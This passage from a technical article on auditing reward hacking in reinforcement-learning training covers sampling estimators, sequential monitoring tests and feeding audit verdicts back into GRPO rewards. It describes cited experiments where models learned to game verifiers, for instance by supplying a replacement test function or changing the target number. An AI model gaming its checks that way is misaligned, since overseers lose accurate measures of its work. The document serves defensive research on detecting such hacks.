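A monitor that catches nearly every hack still saves only 50 reviews if it flags one honest rollout in 20. The last two rows are also too optimistic for small audits. A random sample of 112 reviews would contain, on average, about 0.5 hacks and fewer than one flagged rollout, far too few to show whether the monitor is still as accurate. The formulas describe large samples, and the lowest true rate in the simulations by Chen, Lu and colleagues was 10%.

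In a stratified audit, predictions based only on the flag don't change the estimate. If the team predicts m hacks per rollout in a stratum and its reviewers find an average of ȳ, the corrected estimate is m + (ȳ − m) = ȳ. Suppose earlier audits suggest that 0.2% of unflagged rollouts are hacks, and the team uses this as its prediction. If it then finds no hacks in 300 unflagged reviews, the correction removes the whole 0.2%, and the overall estimate is 0.3% again.

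Predictions help only if they distinguish between rollouts in the same stratum. If a second signal picked out 1,000 unflagged rollouts that contained half of the 200 unflagged hacks, using it as a prediction would lower the variance in the unflagged stratum by about 5%. Making those 1,000 rollouts a separate stratum and reviewing more of them would be more useful.

### Correcting every rate with two numbers

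A tempting shortcut is to measure the signal's sensitivity and specificity once, then use them to correct the flag rate every week without further reviews. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening in 1978. If the hack share is θ, the sensitivity s and the specificity t, the share of rollouts that the signal flags is

p = θs + (1 − θ)(1 − t).

Solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator,

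θ = (p + t − 1) / (s + t − 1).

In the example, the signal flags 5% of rollouts, with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95.28%. The formula gives 0.0028 / 0.5528, or 0.5%.

The numerator is the small difference between the flag rate and the false-positive rate, so a slight change in either has a large effect on the estimate. Suppose the false-positive rate rises from 4.7% to 5.2% the next week, perhaps because the model has started writing longer solutions. If the team keeps using the old specificity, it will report a hack share of 1.4% although the true share is still 0.5%. If the false-positive rate instead falls to 4.2%, the estimate is −0.4%.

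The shortcut also uses labels inefficiently. If sensitivity and specificity are measured on 600 random reviews, the estimated hack share has a standard error of about 1.6 points, more than five times the standard error from counting the hacks in those reviews. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that Rogan-Gladen is never more precise than prediction-powered inference in large samples if the judge is better than chance. They also tested both methods on people's choices between answers from Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with human labels for a tenth of the cases. The 90% intervals for the share of comparisons that Claude won were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan-Gladen.

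### Why the error rates may not carry over

The same problem arises when researchers measure a judge's accuracy on some agents and use it to correct the scores of others. Ameur and colleagues derive the resulting bias exactly. Suppose the original measurements give sensitivity s₀ and specificity t₀, but the judge's actual values on agent a's trajectories are s* and t*. If the agent's true success rate is θ, then with enough data the corrected estimate misses it by

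B = [θ(s* − s₀) + (1 − θ)(t₀ − t*)] / (s₀ + t₀ − 1).

The formula comes from substituting the agent's actual flag rate, θs* + (1 − θ)(1 − t*), into the Rogan-Gladen estimator and subtracting θ. This bias can occur even when the judge favours no agent. The theorem assumes that the judge treats two trajectories with the same characteristics and the same true outcome alike, whichever agent produced them. A judge that makes more mistakes on long trajectories will still have different error rates for agents that produce more of them.

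The formula also applies when θ is the hack share. If that share is 0.5%, the formula multiplies the change in specificity by 0.995 and the change in sensitivity by only 0.005. The half-point rise in false positives therefore adds 0.995 × 0.005 / 0.553, or 0.9 points, to the estimate. A drop in sensitivity from 60% to 30% would lower the estimate by only about 0.27 points, but that is more than half the true hack share.

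AgentRewardBench, a collection of web-agent trajectories with expert labels, suggests that judges' error rates can vary greatly. An earlier analysis, which Ameur and colleagues cite but did not rerun, found that three judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes in the shortest third of the trajectories and 18% to 48% in the longest third. The long trajectories may also have differed in other ways. Taking a majority vote over several runs of a judge doesn't reliably help, because the vote is wrong more often than a single run on any kind of trajectory where the judge is usually wrong.

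Ameur and colleagues simulated four agents 250 times and compared methods on the same attempts. The Rogan-Gladen correction used the judge's exact average sensitivity and specificity on the calibration data, so all its remaining bias came from applying those averages to other agents.

| | Fixed correction | Uniform random audit | Audit targeted by uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest bias for any agent | 24.5 points | below 0.3 points | below 0.3 points |
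| 95% intervals that contained the true rate | 1.6% | 93.9% | 95.0% |

The fixed correction never put all four agents in the right order. Both audits used augmented weighting with known audit probabilities, and usually got the whole order right. (The second version used the uncertainty-based allocation with a random floor.)

Measuring the judge separately on each kind of trajectory helped, but it took many labels. In another simulation, Ameur and colleagues divided trajectories into 48 kinds by length, task and number of tool calls. With 600 calibration labels, only 21% of the target agents' trajectories belonged to kinds with at least five labelled successes and five labelled failures. With 4,800 labels, 80% did, but the average error was still 7.7 points. Reviewing a random 12% of each agent's attempts gave an error of about 2 points. Ameur and colleagues don't report how many attempts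 that was, so it's unclear which method needed fewer labels.

The benchmark is semi-synthetic, and no live judge graded real agents. It also covers success rates, not rare hacks. An average error of 2 percentage points is small for a typical success rate but four times the 0.5% hack share in the example. The results are good evidence about bias, because the proofs apply whatever the rate, but they don't show that augmented weighting can measure such a small share precisely.

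Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the problem in real judgments of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On biology questions, one judge had a *Youden's J* (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) of 0.18 for Gemma's answers and 0.53 for Qwen's. The correction divides any mismatch in calibration by J, so a weak judge magnifies it. When Fiedler used one model's calibration for both, a comparison gave a confident but wrong result about which model was more accurate. Checking whether J differs between models requires labels for each, which removes much of the saving.

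Rogan-Gladen remains useful for correcting human reviewers' mistakes. Suppose careful second reviews remove all false reports, but reviewers recognise only 60% of hacks. The weighted hack share would then average 0.3%, and dividing by 0.6 gives the true 0.5%. With specificity near 100%, false alarms no longer dominate the estimate, but the sensitivity is still uncertain. The interval of 41% to 77% from 30 planted hacks corresponds to hack shares from 0.73% down to 0.39%, before any sampling error. If planted hacks are easier to spot than natural ones, the corrected share will be too low.

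### Rollouts with no chance of review

Weighting cannot correct for rollouts that the audit could never have selected, because each rollout's weight is one divided by its selection probability, and theirs is zero. Statistics Canada's *Variance estimation for the Horvitz-Thompson estimator* notes that if a design excludes any part of the population, the population total cannot be estimated without bias.

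The team can still calculate a range for the overall hack share. If the reviewable rollouts contribute ν to that share and a fraction ρ of all rollouts had no chance of review, the true share lies between ν and ν + ρ. In the example, reviewing only flagged rollouts leaves a range of 0.3% to 95.3%, even if the team measures the flagged group perfectly.

Small exclusions matter too when hacks are rare. Suppose the review tool can't open 2,000 of the 100,000 rollouts because their transcripts are too long. None or all of these could be hacks, so the range for the overall hack share is 2 percentage points wide, four times the share itself. To keep the range within 0.1 points, the team could exclude at most 100 rollouts. But if the team finds another way to open the long transcripts, reviews 30 at random and finds no hacks, the 95% upper limit on the hack share among all 2,000 is 9.5%. At that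 limit, the 2,000 rollouts would add about 0.19 points to the overall share.

Outside knowledge can also narrow the range. If engineers have good reason to believe that no more than 1% of unflagged rollouts are hacks, an audit of flagged rollouts alone puts the overall hack rate between 0.3% and 1.25%. The upper limit is only as reliable as that belief, which the audit does not test.

When some cases have no calibration data, extrapolating from similar cases can be worse than reporting a range. In an example by Ameur and colleagues, a fifth of an agent's trajectories had no usable calibration data, so its success rate could be anywhere from 44.5% to 64.5%. The true rate was 52.5%. Applying the judge's accuracy on short trajectories to all trajectories gave an estimate of 43.1%, which is below that range.

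If reviewers also exclude transcripts after the draw because they find them confusing, the real audit probabilities no longer match those the team recorded. Song and colleagues found that when an item's chance of being labeled depended on its unknown outcome, every method they tested gave biased estimates, including the one that used only the labels. A set-aside transcript should therefore go to another reviewer. If nobody can decide, the team can calculate the hack share twice, counting all undecided cases first as honest and then as hacks.

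### Trusting the draw or trusting a model

Horvitz-Thompson and augmented weighting are *design-based*, meaning that they are unbiased because of how the team sampled the rollouts. For this to hold, the team must sample with the probabilities it recorded, every rollout must have a nonzero chance of being selected, and the reviewers' verdicts must be right. The team controls the first two conditions and can test the third with planted hacks.

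A *model-based* estimate, such as Rogan-Gladen with old error rates, relies on assumptions about rollouts that nobody reviewed. Another model-based method uses three judges and no human labels. If the judges make independent mistakes on rollouts of the same kind, their verdicts tend to agree only because each responds to the truth. The strength and pattern of their agreement can then be used to estimate both their accuracy and the true rate. But judges often share mistakes. Kohli found an average error correlation of 0.39. In simulations by Ameur and colleagues, increasing this dependence raised the three-judge method's average error from 0.9 to 3.4 points, while the average error of a random audit of 10% of cases stayed at or below 1 point.

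Model-based estimates can be useful because they vary less from week to week. If the team has reviewed 300 unflagged rollouts a week for ten weeks, it will have found about six hacks among 3,000. Using this ten-week average for the unflagged group lowers the standard error of this week's overall estimate from 0.26 to about 0.1 percentage points, and the estimate no longer falls to 0.3% when the team finds no hacks in a week's unflagged sample.

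Pooling assumes that unflagged hacks are as common now as they were on average over those ten weeks. If a new exploit doubled them to 400 this week, 300 unflagged reviews would still find none 28% of the time, and the pooled estimate would barely move. The team should therefore report the weighted estimate from this week's reviews, with its wide interval, beside the pooled one. If the verifier changes or reward jumps, the team has reason to rely on this week's reviews alone.

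## Auditing throughout a training run

A clean weekly audit is evidence only about that week's model. Because training rewards hacks, a type of hack that is too rare to find this week may be common next month. How long a clean result stays useful depends on how fast the share of hacks can grow.

### When the hack share grows

Moya and colleagues derive the exact condition for growth in a simplified model of training, with a fixed verifier and smooth, noise-free updates. They write q for the hack share and p for the probability that the verifier accepts a response. They sort responses into correct ones (G), hacks (H) and rejected ones (N). Each group has a vector, s_G, s_H or s_N, which is the change to the model's parameters that raises the log of that group's probability fastest. The hack share grows if and only if

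(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0 (Proposition 3.2).

The part that contains q is *hack bias*. Hacks are a fraction q of the accepted responses, so they supply that fraction of the training reward. Hack bias is never negative, and it increases with q if the vectors stay the same, so hacking can lead to more hacking. The rest of the expression is *leakage*. It is positive if the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct responses, and negative if learning to solve the tasks makes hacks less likely relative to correct responses.

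The hack share can grow while the model also gives more correct responses, because it may be getting more of everything accepted. The probability of a correct response is p(1 − q). Writing ṗ and q̇ for the rates of change, that probability falls when

pq̇ > (1 − q)ṗ,

which means that the shift toward hacks costs more correct responses than rising acceptance adds. Reward rises while correctness falls at some point in training if and only if this inequality holds at some moment (Proposition 3.1).

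Moya and colleagues tested the theory on contextual bandits, simple models that choose from a fixed list of responses with known labels. The model started with a two-thirds chance of choosing an accepted response. With a starting hack share of 10%, reward and correctness rose together. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. In this setup, leakage starts at −1 and hack bias at 4q, so the hack share initially grows only if it starts above 25%.

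By that calculation, the running example's 0.5% hack share would shrink. But when the researchers changed the rejected responses so that leakage started at +1, any hack share would have grown at first. Whether rare hacks become more or less common therefore depends almost entirely on leakage, and calculating leakage requires knowing which accepted responses are hacks.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) suggests what positive leakage looks like in language models trained on arithmetic with a verifier that wrongly accepts certain answers. When the verifier accepted any answer close to the right number, the proportion of wrong answers it accepted rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer halved the range of accepted errors but gave worse results, so a lower initial error rate was no protection.

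The researchers also had the verifier accept any response that contained a chosen three-token phrase. The less common phrases spread if they tended to appear in correct responses and faded if they tended to appear in wrong ones. However, the phrases were chosen from those that appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's responses, so even the less common ones were far more frequent than the example's hacks.

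Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar pattern with a judging model that gave a bonus for one planted feature, such as self-praise. On both of their datasets, the model being trained exploited a feature sooner if it had been associated with good responses early in training. On one dataset, exploitation began at step 116 for the feature most associated with good responses and at step 478 for the least associated. In two of the eight settings, hacking never grew substantially. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* also reports that getting models to hack through reinforcement learning was harder than expected, so growth isn't inevitable.

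A rare hack can still become common during training. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes training a small model to write stories while secretly rewarding one word. "Midnight" appeared in 1.56% of stories before training and reached 50% after 18 steps. "Copper" started at 0.31% and took 45 steps to reach 50%, and "Tuesday" rose from 0.16% to 47.7% in 100 steps. The company concludes that no hack is too rare for training to amplify. But all its starting rates match whole-number counts out of 640 stories, so "Tuesday" probably appeared in only one, and the experiment provides little evidence about hacks much rarer than that.

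### Predicting the onset

If a team knew roughly when hacking would become widespread, it could save its reviews for the period before. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) tried to predict the onset, defined as the first step at which at least half of rollouts are hacks. The study collected 325 training runs on programming problems with planted loopholes. Models that hacked more often before training did not always reach the onset sooner. The timing also depended on the learning rate, the order of the tasks and the number of attempts per task, and varied between repeated runs with the same settings. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) likewise reports that hacking can emerge earlier or later in training.

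SimHack learns from a few completed runs how rewarding a hack on one task changes behaviour on others, then simulates runs with new settings. After learning from ten runs of a small model, it predicted the median onset for a larger one with an average error of 11.3% over eight training setups. Predictions from five real runs of each setup had an average error of 23.5%. Both methods had zero error on one setup, probably because none of its runs reached the onset. Without that setup, the errors are about 13% and 27%.

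The method needs earlier runs in the same environment and an automatic detector for the loophole, so it can't predict an exploit that nobody knows about. An onset of 50% is also very late for an audit. If the hack share doubles at a steady pace, it passes 0.5% between six and seven doublings before it reaches 50%.

### How long the first find takes

If a constant share q of rollouts are hacks, reviewers must read 1/q random rollouts on average to find the first one. For a share of 0.5%, that is 200 reviews, or 2.3 days if the team spreads its 600 weekly reviews evenly. For an exploit that produces one hack a week in 100,000 rollouts, it is 100,000 reviews, or 167 weeks.

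Reviewers find the first hack sooner when the share of rollouts that are hacks is growing. Suppose this share grows exponentially at rate r, which is 0.693 divided by the doubling time, and reviewers read m rollouts per week. While the share rises from q to q + dq, they read m·dq/(rq) rollouts. Each is a hack with probability q, so they find m·dq/r hacks on average, whatever q is. The rise in the share before the first find therefore follows an exponential distribution with a mean of r/m, and has a 95% chance of being below 3r/m. *Quantifying the hidden costs of imperfect detection for early detection surveillance* (Mastin, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2019) uses the same result to plan inspections for plant diseases.

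The table applies this to an exploit that starts at one rollout in 100,000, with 600 random reviews a week.

| Doubling time | Average wait for the first find | Average hack share by then | 95% chance that the share is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | 167 weeks | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| Four weeks | 17 weeks | 0.03% | 0.09% |
| One week | 6 weeks | 0.12% | 0.35% |
| One day | 9 days | 0.8% | 2.4% |

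Doubling the number of reviews halves the average share of verifier failures at the first find, but the find comes earlier by only about the time that share takes to double.

The number of hacks that training rewards before a reviewer sees one doesn't depend on how fast hacking grows. The team reviews 0.6% of rollouts, so on average one hack in 167 gets a review. The model has learned from nearly all of those 167 hacks before anyone sees one, whether they occur over three years or nine days.

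Repeated audits raise the chance of finding at least one hack. By time t, that chance is 1 − ∏(1 − q_x)ⁿ, where q_x is the share of hacks at time step x and n is the number of reviews per step (*Sample size calculations for pathogen variant surveillance*). If the share is 0.01% at the first weekly audit and doubles every week, it reaches 0.16% by the fifth audit, which has a 62% chance of finding a hack. The chance that at least one of the five audits finds one is 84%.

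Slow verdicts and missed hacks raise the average share of hacks at the first find. Mastin and colleagues' formula multiplies this share by e^(rλ)/s, where r is the growth rate, λ is the delay before an infection becomes detectable and s is the sensitivity of the inspection. For a spot audit, λ can be the time between a rollout and its verdict. If the share doubles weekly, verdicts take a week and reviewers recognise 60% of hacks, the average share at the first find rises from 0.12% to 0.39%.

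### Tests that run continuously

Acceptance plans with a fixed sample size waste reviews when the answer is clear early. Abraham Wald's *sequential probability ratio test* instead updates a running score after every review and stops when the score reaches a limit. Suppose the team wants to distinguish a hack share of 0.1% from one of 0.5%, with a 5% risk of error either way. A hack is five times as likely under the higher share, so it adds ln 5, or 1.61, to the score. A correct rollout adds ln(0.995/0.999), or −0.004. The team rejects the verifier if the score reaches ln 19, or 2.94, and accepts it at −2.94.

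With no hacks, the team accepts after 734 reviews, and each hack found adds about 400 more. The test takes about 800 reviews on average if the true share is 0.5% and 1,150 if it is 0.1%, while the fixed plan with the same risks takes about 1,830. But Wald's calculation assumes that the share stays constant during the test, and acceptance is not evidence about the weeks after it.

In 1943, Harold Dodge published a sampling plan for continuous production. Inspectors check every item until i in a row are good, then check only a random fraction f of items. As soon as they find a defect, they go back to checking everything. In a factory, full inspection removes the defects, but a verifier team gets that benefit only if reviewers read the rollouts before the training update, which is rarely possible.

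Dodge's plan also requires the most reviews when hacking spreads. With i = 200 and f = 0.2%, a hack share of 0.1% would take about 240 reviews per 100,000 rollouts, and a share of 0.5% about 540. At 2%, reviewers would rarely see 200 correct rollouts in a row, so the plan would take 10,200 reviews, or 1,700 hours. A team that uses the plan should set a limit at which it pauses training instead of continuing to review.

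The *cumulative-sum chart*, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, fits a training run better because it is designed to detect a change. It uses nearly the same scores as Wald's test but never accepts. The team could add 400 points for each hack and subtract one for each correct rollout, without letting the total fall below zero. If the alarm is set at 1,000 points, three hacks will trigger it as long as there are at most 200 correct rollouts between the first and the third.

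If the hack share stays at 0.1%, this chart gives a false alarm about every 36,500 reviews, or once in 61 weeks. The alarm comes after about 890 reviews on average if the share is 0.5%, and after about 155, or less than two days, if it is 2%. The chart suits a verifier with a known, tolerable level of hacking. A team that wants to repair every exploit should investigate each hack without waiting for an alarm.

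### Why repeated looks break ordinary intervals

Repeatedly recalculating a 95% confidence interval and stopping when the result looks good increases the chance of a wrong conclusion. For example, suppose the team runs a new audit of 600 reviews every week and declares the verifier safe after the first clean one. If the hack share stays at 0.5%, each audit has only a 4.9% chance of being clean, but there is a 64% chance that at least one of the first 20 is clean.

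Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits of an AI agent's success rate and recalculated the interval after each of up to 3,000 attempts. The ordinary 95% interval contained the true rate at every look in only 53.5% of the audits. A *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals designed to be correct at all looks together, did so in 99.5%, but it was wider on average at the final look.

A confidence sequence works like a series of bets against each possible value θ of the true rate. After each attempt, the auditor multiplies a running total by 1 + λW, where W is the audit-weighted result minus θ and λ is a small stake. If θ is correct, W averages zero, so the bets are fair and a total that starts at 1 keeps an expected value of 1. By Ville's inequality, such a total has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The auditor therefore rules out every θ whose total reaches 20 and keeps the rest.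 (Ameur and colleagues average several totals, with positive and negative stakes, to catch errors in both directions.)

The stakes must be smaller than the random floor. Otherwise, a reviewed rollout with a large weight could make the total negative. With a low floor, the stakes are therefore small and the interval narrows slowly.

The guarantee also assumes that the expected result stays the same throughout, and Ameur and colleagues explicitly exclude updates to the agent. A training run breaks this assumption because it updates the agent at every step. The team could freeze a checkpoint and have it attempt independently chosen tasks, but the result would apply only to that checkpoint.

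A simpler method for a changing model is to divide the allowed error among a planned number of audits. With ten weekly audits and a total risk of 5%, each audit gets 0.5%. An audit that finds no hacks then needs about 1,060 random reviews, instead of 598, to rule out a hack share of 0.5%. All ten conclusions hold together with at least 95% confidence, even if the share changes every week, because each conclusion covers only its own week.

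### Dating the start of a hack

After finding a hack, the team needs to know when the hack began in order to choose a checkpoint to return to and decide which rewards to distrust. Wang and colleagues tested ways to find the onset in six training runs. They had planted features that the judge rewarded with a bonus, so they could score every response with and without that bonus. They placed the onset where the gap between the two scores and the frequency of the feature among high-scoring responses both passed set thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common onset.

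The best detector, an AI agent that saw only the tasks, scoring criteria, responses and total scores, came within 16 steps of the onset of hacking in five of the six runs. It was 82 steps late in the sixth, where the model adopted a three-part format so gradually that the onset could be anywhere from step 301 to step 443, depending on the threshold. A simpler monitor read three responses at each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judged each step separately. It missed the hacking in three of the six runs, probably because a stock phrase looks harmless until a reader sees it replace more varied endings.

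In a separate trial, an agent compared little more than the first and last checkpoints. It recognised the hack but dated its onset to step 631, the end of the run, when it had begun at step 116. Comparing the two ends of a run can show that behaviour changed, but not when it changed.

Successful agents first sampled checkpoints across the whole run and identified a suspicious pattern. They then measured how common the pattern was at several points, found the stretch where it rose, and read more responses there. Wang and colleagues recommend the same procedure to human auditors, and say that a convincing report should include examples from before, during and after the rise.

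Finding when a common hack began takes few reviews. If the hack is absent before its onset and makes up 30% of rollouts afterward, ten rollouts from a checkpoint after the onset have a 97% chance of including it. Halving the interval with each check would locate the onset among 631 steps in ten checks, or 100 reviews. If the hack's share only rises to 0.5%, each check needs about 600 reviews, and the search takes 6,000. In that case, the team should write a program that searches saved rollouts for the known exploit, which requires having kept rollouts from the entire run.

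Halving also assumes that the hack appears once and stays. A broad first sweep guards against missing one that comes and goes.

### How often to audit

The team can first choose q*, the highest hack share it is willing to let a new exploit reach. By the growth formula, a 95% chance of finding the exploit before it reaches that share takes m = 3r/(sq*) random reviews per week, or about 2.1/(sq*) per doubling time. If q* is 0.5% and reviewers are perfect, that is 415 reviews per doubling time.

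| Doubling time | Reviews a week | Hours a week, at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Four weeks | 104 | 17 |
| One week | 415 | 69 |
| Two days | 1,450 | 242 |
| One day | 2,910 | 485 |

If sensitivity is 60%, every figure rises by two-thirds. Weekly doubling would then need 115 hours a week, more than the 100 available in the example.

Auditing more than once per doubling time gains little. Suppose the team does the same total number of reviews, but in batches at regular intervals, each drawn from the newest rollouts. With one audit per doubling time, the average share when the failure is first found is only 4% higher than with continuous reviewing. With one audit every two doublings, it is 17% higher. With one every seven doublings, as when the share doubles daily and the team audits weekly, it is more than five times as high.

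Reading only the newest rollouts can miss a hack that occurs only while training uses a particular set of tasks. *Quantification of the sensitivity of early detection surveillance* calculates the chance of early detection as the proportion of the population under surveillance, times the chance of a test within the target period, times the sensitivity of the test. With a target of seven days and a test every four weeks, the chance of a test within the target period is 25%. A team that audits only the newest rollouts every four weeks would likewise miss three-quarters of the hacks that last a week, however many rollouts it reads each time. Drawing a few rollouts every day and reviewing them promptly avoids both missing these short-lived hacks and detecting hacks late.

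Review cost also affects which kind of review to use. Mastin and colleagues compare methods by their cost per inspection, divided by sensitivity and multiplied by e^(rλ), where r is the disease's growth rate and λ is the delay before a method can detect an infection. For a disease of rhododendrons, a £16 test kit could detect infection 11 days sooner than a £10 visual inspection. The kit still cost 1.9 times as much for the same protection, because it missed more infections and the disease took about 210 days to double, so earlier detection helped little. The kit would have been worth its cost only if the disease doubled about every 11 days or faster.

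By the same calculation, ten-minute readings with 60% sensitivity require 17 minutes of reviewer time per hack they could catch, while hour-long reviews require at least 60. If verdicts from both arrive equally fast, quick readings are therefore better for early warning, unless they always miss a particular kind of hack.

Some hacks spread too fast for human auditors to keep up while training continues. In one of Prime Intellect's experiments, the share of responses containing the rewarded word rose from almost zero to half in about 20 steps. The company's example run of 100 steps took 30 minutes, so 20 steps would take about six minutes. A team that expects such growth should schedule audits by training step and pause the run at each one until the auditors have given their verdicts.

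The team has to estimate the doubling time from earlier runs, or by counting a known exploit in saved rollouts from successive checkpoints. New exploits may spread faster than old ones, so it is safer to use the fastest growth seen so far than the average. Deng and colleagues found that changing the task order, the learning rate or the number of attempts per task could shift the onset considerably. After such a change, the team should audit more often until it has measured the growth rate again.

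## What happens when audit results feed back into training

A team can also use its reviewers' verdicts in training by lowering the reward of each confirmed hack before the model learns from it. How much this helps depends on how the training algorithm turns rewards into updates, because an update can reinforce one hack strongly and an identical one not at all.

### How GRPO reinforces a lone hack

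GRPO samples a group of answers, or rollouts, for each task and calculates each rollout's *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, usually divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update makes rollouts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

Suppose the model attempts a task eight times, and an accepted rollout earns 1 and a rejected one 0. If the verifier accepts only one rollout, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.354, so the accepted rollout has an advantage of 0.875/0.354, or 2.47. If the verifier accepts seven, each has an advantage of only 0.125/0.354, or 0.35. In general, if k of K rollouts pass, each pass has an advantage of

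√[(K − 1)(K − k) / (Kk)].

| Accepted rollouts out of eight | Advantage of each accepted rollout | Advantage of each rejected rollout | Total over accepted rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.47 | −0.35 | 2.47 |
| 2 | 1.62 | −0.54 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 0.94 | −0.94 | 3.74 |
| 7 | 0.35 | −2.47 | 2.47 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 |

The verifier gives hacks and correct answers the same reward, so these figures apply to both. A hack gets the strongest reinforcement when every other rollout in its group fails. Four hacks in one group get more reinforcement in total, but removing it takes four reviews, so each review removes 0.94, compared with 2.47 for a lone hack. If all eight rollouts pass, the group has no effect on the model, even if all eight are hacks.

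### What a caught hack should earn

The obvious correction is to give a caught hack the same reward as a rejected answer. In a group with four hacks and four failures, catching all four hacks makes all eight rewards equal, so every advantage becomes zero and the group no longer pushes the model toward the hack or away from it. Uncaught hacks in other groups still get full reinforcement.

In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li and colleagues propose a *reflected penalty*. If a pass earns *a* and a failure earns *b*, a caught hack earns 2*b* − *a*, which is as far below a failure as a pass is above one. With rewards of 1 and 0, the penalty is −1. In the group of four hacks and four failures, penalizing all four hacks lowers the average from 0.5 to −0.5 and leaves the standard deviation unchanged, so each hack's advantage changes from 0.94 to −0.94.

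Even with this penalty, random audits need a large budget. Suppose the team audits such a group with probability π. The group's hacks have an advantage of −A if the team audits it and A otherwise, so their average advantage is (1 − 2π)A. Random audits therefore discourage the hacks on average only if they cover more than half of these groups. Auditing a third of them reduces the average advantage to about a third of A, and auditing 0.6% of them, as in the running example, reduces it only to 98.8% of A.

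### Checking the groups with the fewest passes first

Li and colleagues tested whether a better choice of groups could make a smaller budget work. They replaced human reviewers with a *strong verifier*, an automatic check that is more reliable than the ordinary one but costs more. In each batch, their rule checks whole groups, starting with those that have the fewest accepted rollouts, until it has used its budget. They prove that this order leaves the least total advantage on hacks among rules that audit whole groups, choose them only by the number of accepted rollouts and give every caught hack the same reward. The proof assumes that the value of a review doesn't rise with the number of accepted rollouts.

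They ran the experiments in two environments. The LeetCode one comes from *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*.

| | LeetCode | Countdown-Code |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Solve a programming problem | Combine given numbers to reach a target |
| Main hack | Supply a replacement for the test function | Change the target |
| Strong verifier | The problem's real tests | A check against the original numbers and target |
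| Model | Qwen3-4B, training a small add-on | Qwen2.5-3B, training all parameters |
| Rollouts per step | 16 tasks, 16 attempts each | 32 tasks, 8 attempts each |
| Hacks at the start | 24.2% of all rollouts | 25.4% of all rollouts |
| Budget | 33% of accepted rollouts | 28% of accepted rollouts |
| Reward for a pass, a failure and a caught hack | 3.5, 0.5 and −2.5 | 1.2, 0.2 and −0.8 |

Every run lasted 40 steps. The main comparisons used three random seeds, and most of the others used one. The researchers recorded their decision rules before each comparison began. The LeetCode results show how much the choice of groups mattered when the penalty and budget rule were the same.

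| Rollouts that the strong verifier checked | Hacks in the last ten steps, as a share of all rollouts | Checks used |
|---|---|---|
| None (one seed) | 53% | 0 |
| Single rollouts at random | 46% to 56% | about 2,650 |
| Whole groups in random order | 36% to 52% | 2,451 to 2,714 |
| Whole groups, fewest passes first | 0.2% or less | 1,314 to 1,385 |

Checking low-pass groups first removed nearly all hacking within about ten steps in all three seeds. It used about half as many checks because the budget was a fraction of accepted rollouts, and fewer rollouts were accepted once the hacks were gone. In the first five steps, 55% to 63% of its checks found a hack, compared with 44% to 46% for random order. The difference is modest, so much of the benefit probably came from catching the hacks with the largest advantages.

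The models behaved the same way on problems they had not trained on. After audits in random order, 49% to 62% of their answers were hacks, compared with 0.3% or less after low-pass-first audits. Accuracy did not detectably differ between the two audit orders. In Countdown-Code, one training run with random-order audits ended with 50% hacks, compared with 0.08% for low-pass-first, and its accuracy on new problems was 5.3 percentage points lower.

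The hack counts understate how often the models tried the exploit. A LeetCode answer that replaces the test function but also solves the problem passes the real tests, so it isn't counted as a hack. With random-order audits, 84% to 95% of late rollouts replaced the test function, compared with less than 0.4% under the low-pass-first rule. On new problems, the random-order models replaced it in nearly all their answers, but only 2% of their answers to the easiest third of problems were hacks, compared with 32% for the hardest third. An audit of easy tasks could therefore find few hacks in a model that attempts the exploit nearly every time. Reviewers should record these attempts even when the answer is right.

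### When low-pass-first audits fail

In a single-seed LeetCode test, the strong verifier checked the eight lowest-pass groups at each step. This rule worked only with the reflected penalty, which brought hacking down to 0.04%. When caught hacks only lost their reward, hacking ended at 46%, no better than the 42% from checking eight random groups.

Even checking every accepted rollout didn't reliably stop hacking when caught hacks only lost their reward. Under that rule, the late hacking rates in three seeds were 1.4%, 8.4% and 21.1%, while the reflected penalty reduced the rate to zero in all three. Hacking probably persisted partly because correct answers that also replaced the test function still earned full reward, which reinforced replacing it.

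The penalty could not make up for too small an audit budget. Late hacking in LeetCode was 40% and 45% in two seeds when 10% of accepted rollouts were checked, but below 0.3% in both when 20% were checked. At 10%, the corrections in audited groups were too few to outweigh the reinforcement of hacks in unaudited groups.

Raising the penalty from −2.5 to −11.5 at the 10% budget helped only briefly. Hacking fell to 2% around steps 16 to 20, was back at 10% by the end of the run, and reached 45% within ten steps of a continuation. Dividing by the standard deviation largely cancels a heavier penalty, because the penalty also increases the spread of rewards in the group. In a group whose only passes are caught hacks, any reward below a failure's gives practically the same advantages. Consistent with this, a penalty of −0.25 suppressed hacking at the 33% budget just as −2.5 did. What worked at 10%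 was to multiply the change in the audited groups' advantages by 3.1 after the division, which brought late hacking to 0.04%. (These variations had one seed each.)

To predict whether an audit budget would be large enough, Li and colleagues added up the advantages that each design would leave on hacks in about 1,000 groups from the starting checkpoint. A negative total predicted that hacking would nearly disappear, and a positive total predicted that it would persist. These predictions were right for 33 of 39 runs. But the size of the total didn't show which of two designs was better. In a pilot that started from a later checkpoint with a 20% budget, a more elaborate rule had the more negative total throughout but ended with 48% hacking, compared with 31% for low-pass-first. The 31% also suggests that a budget that works early in training may fail later. The calculation requires knowing which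 rollouts in the sample are hacks, so with human auditors it would use up many reviews.

### Unbiased corrections add noise

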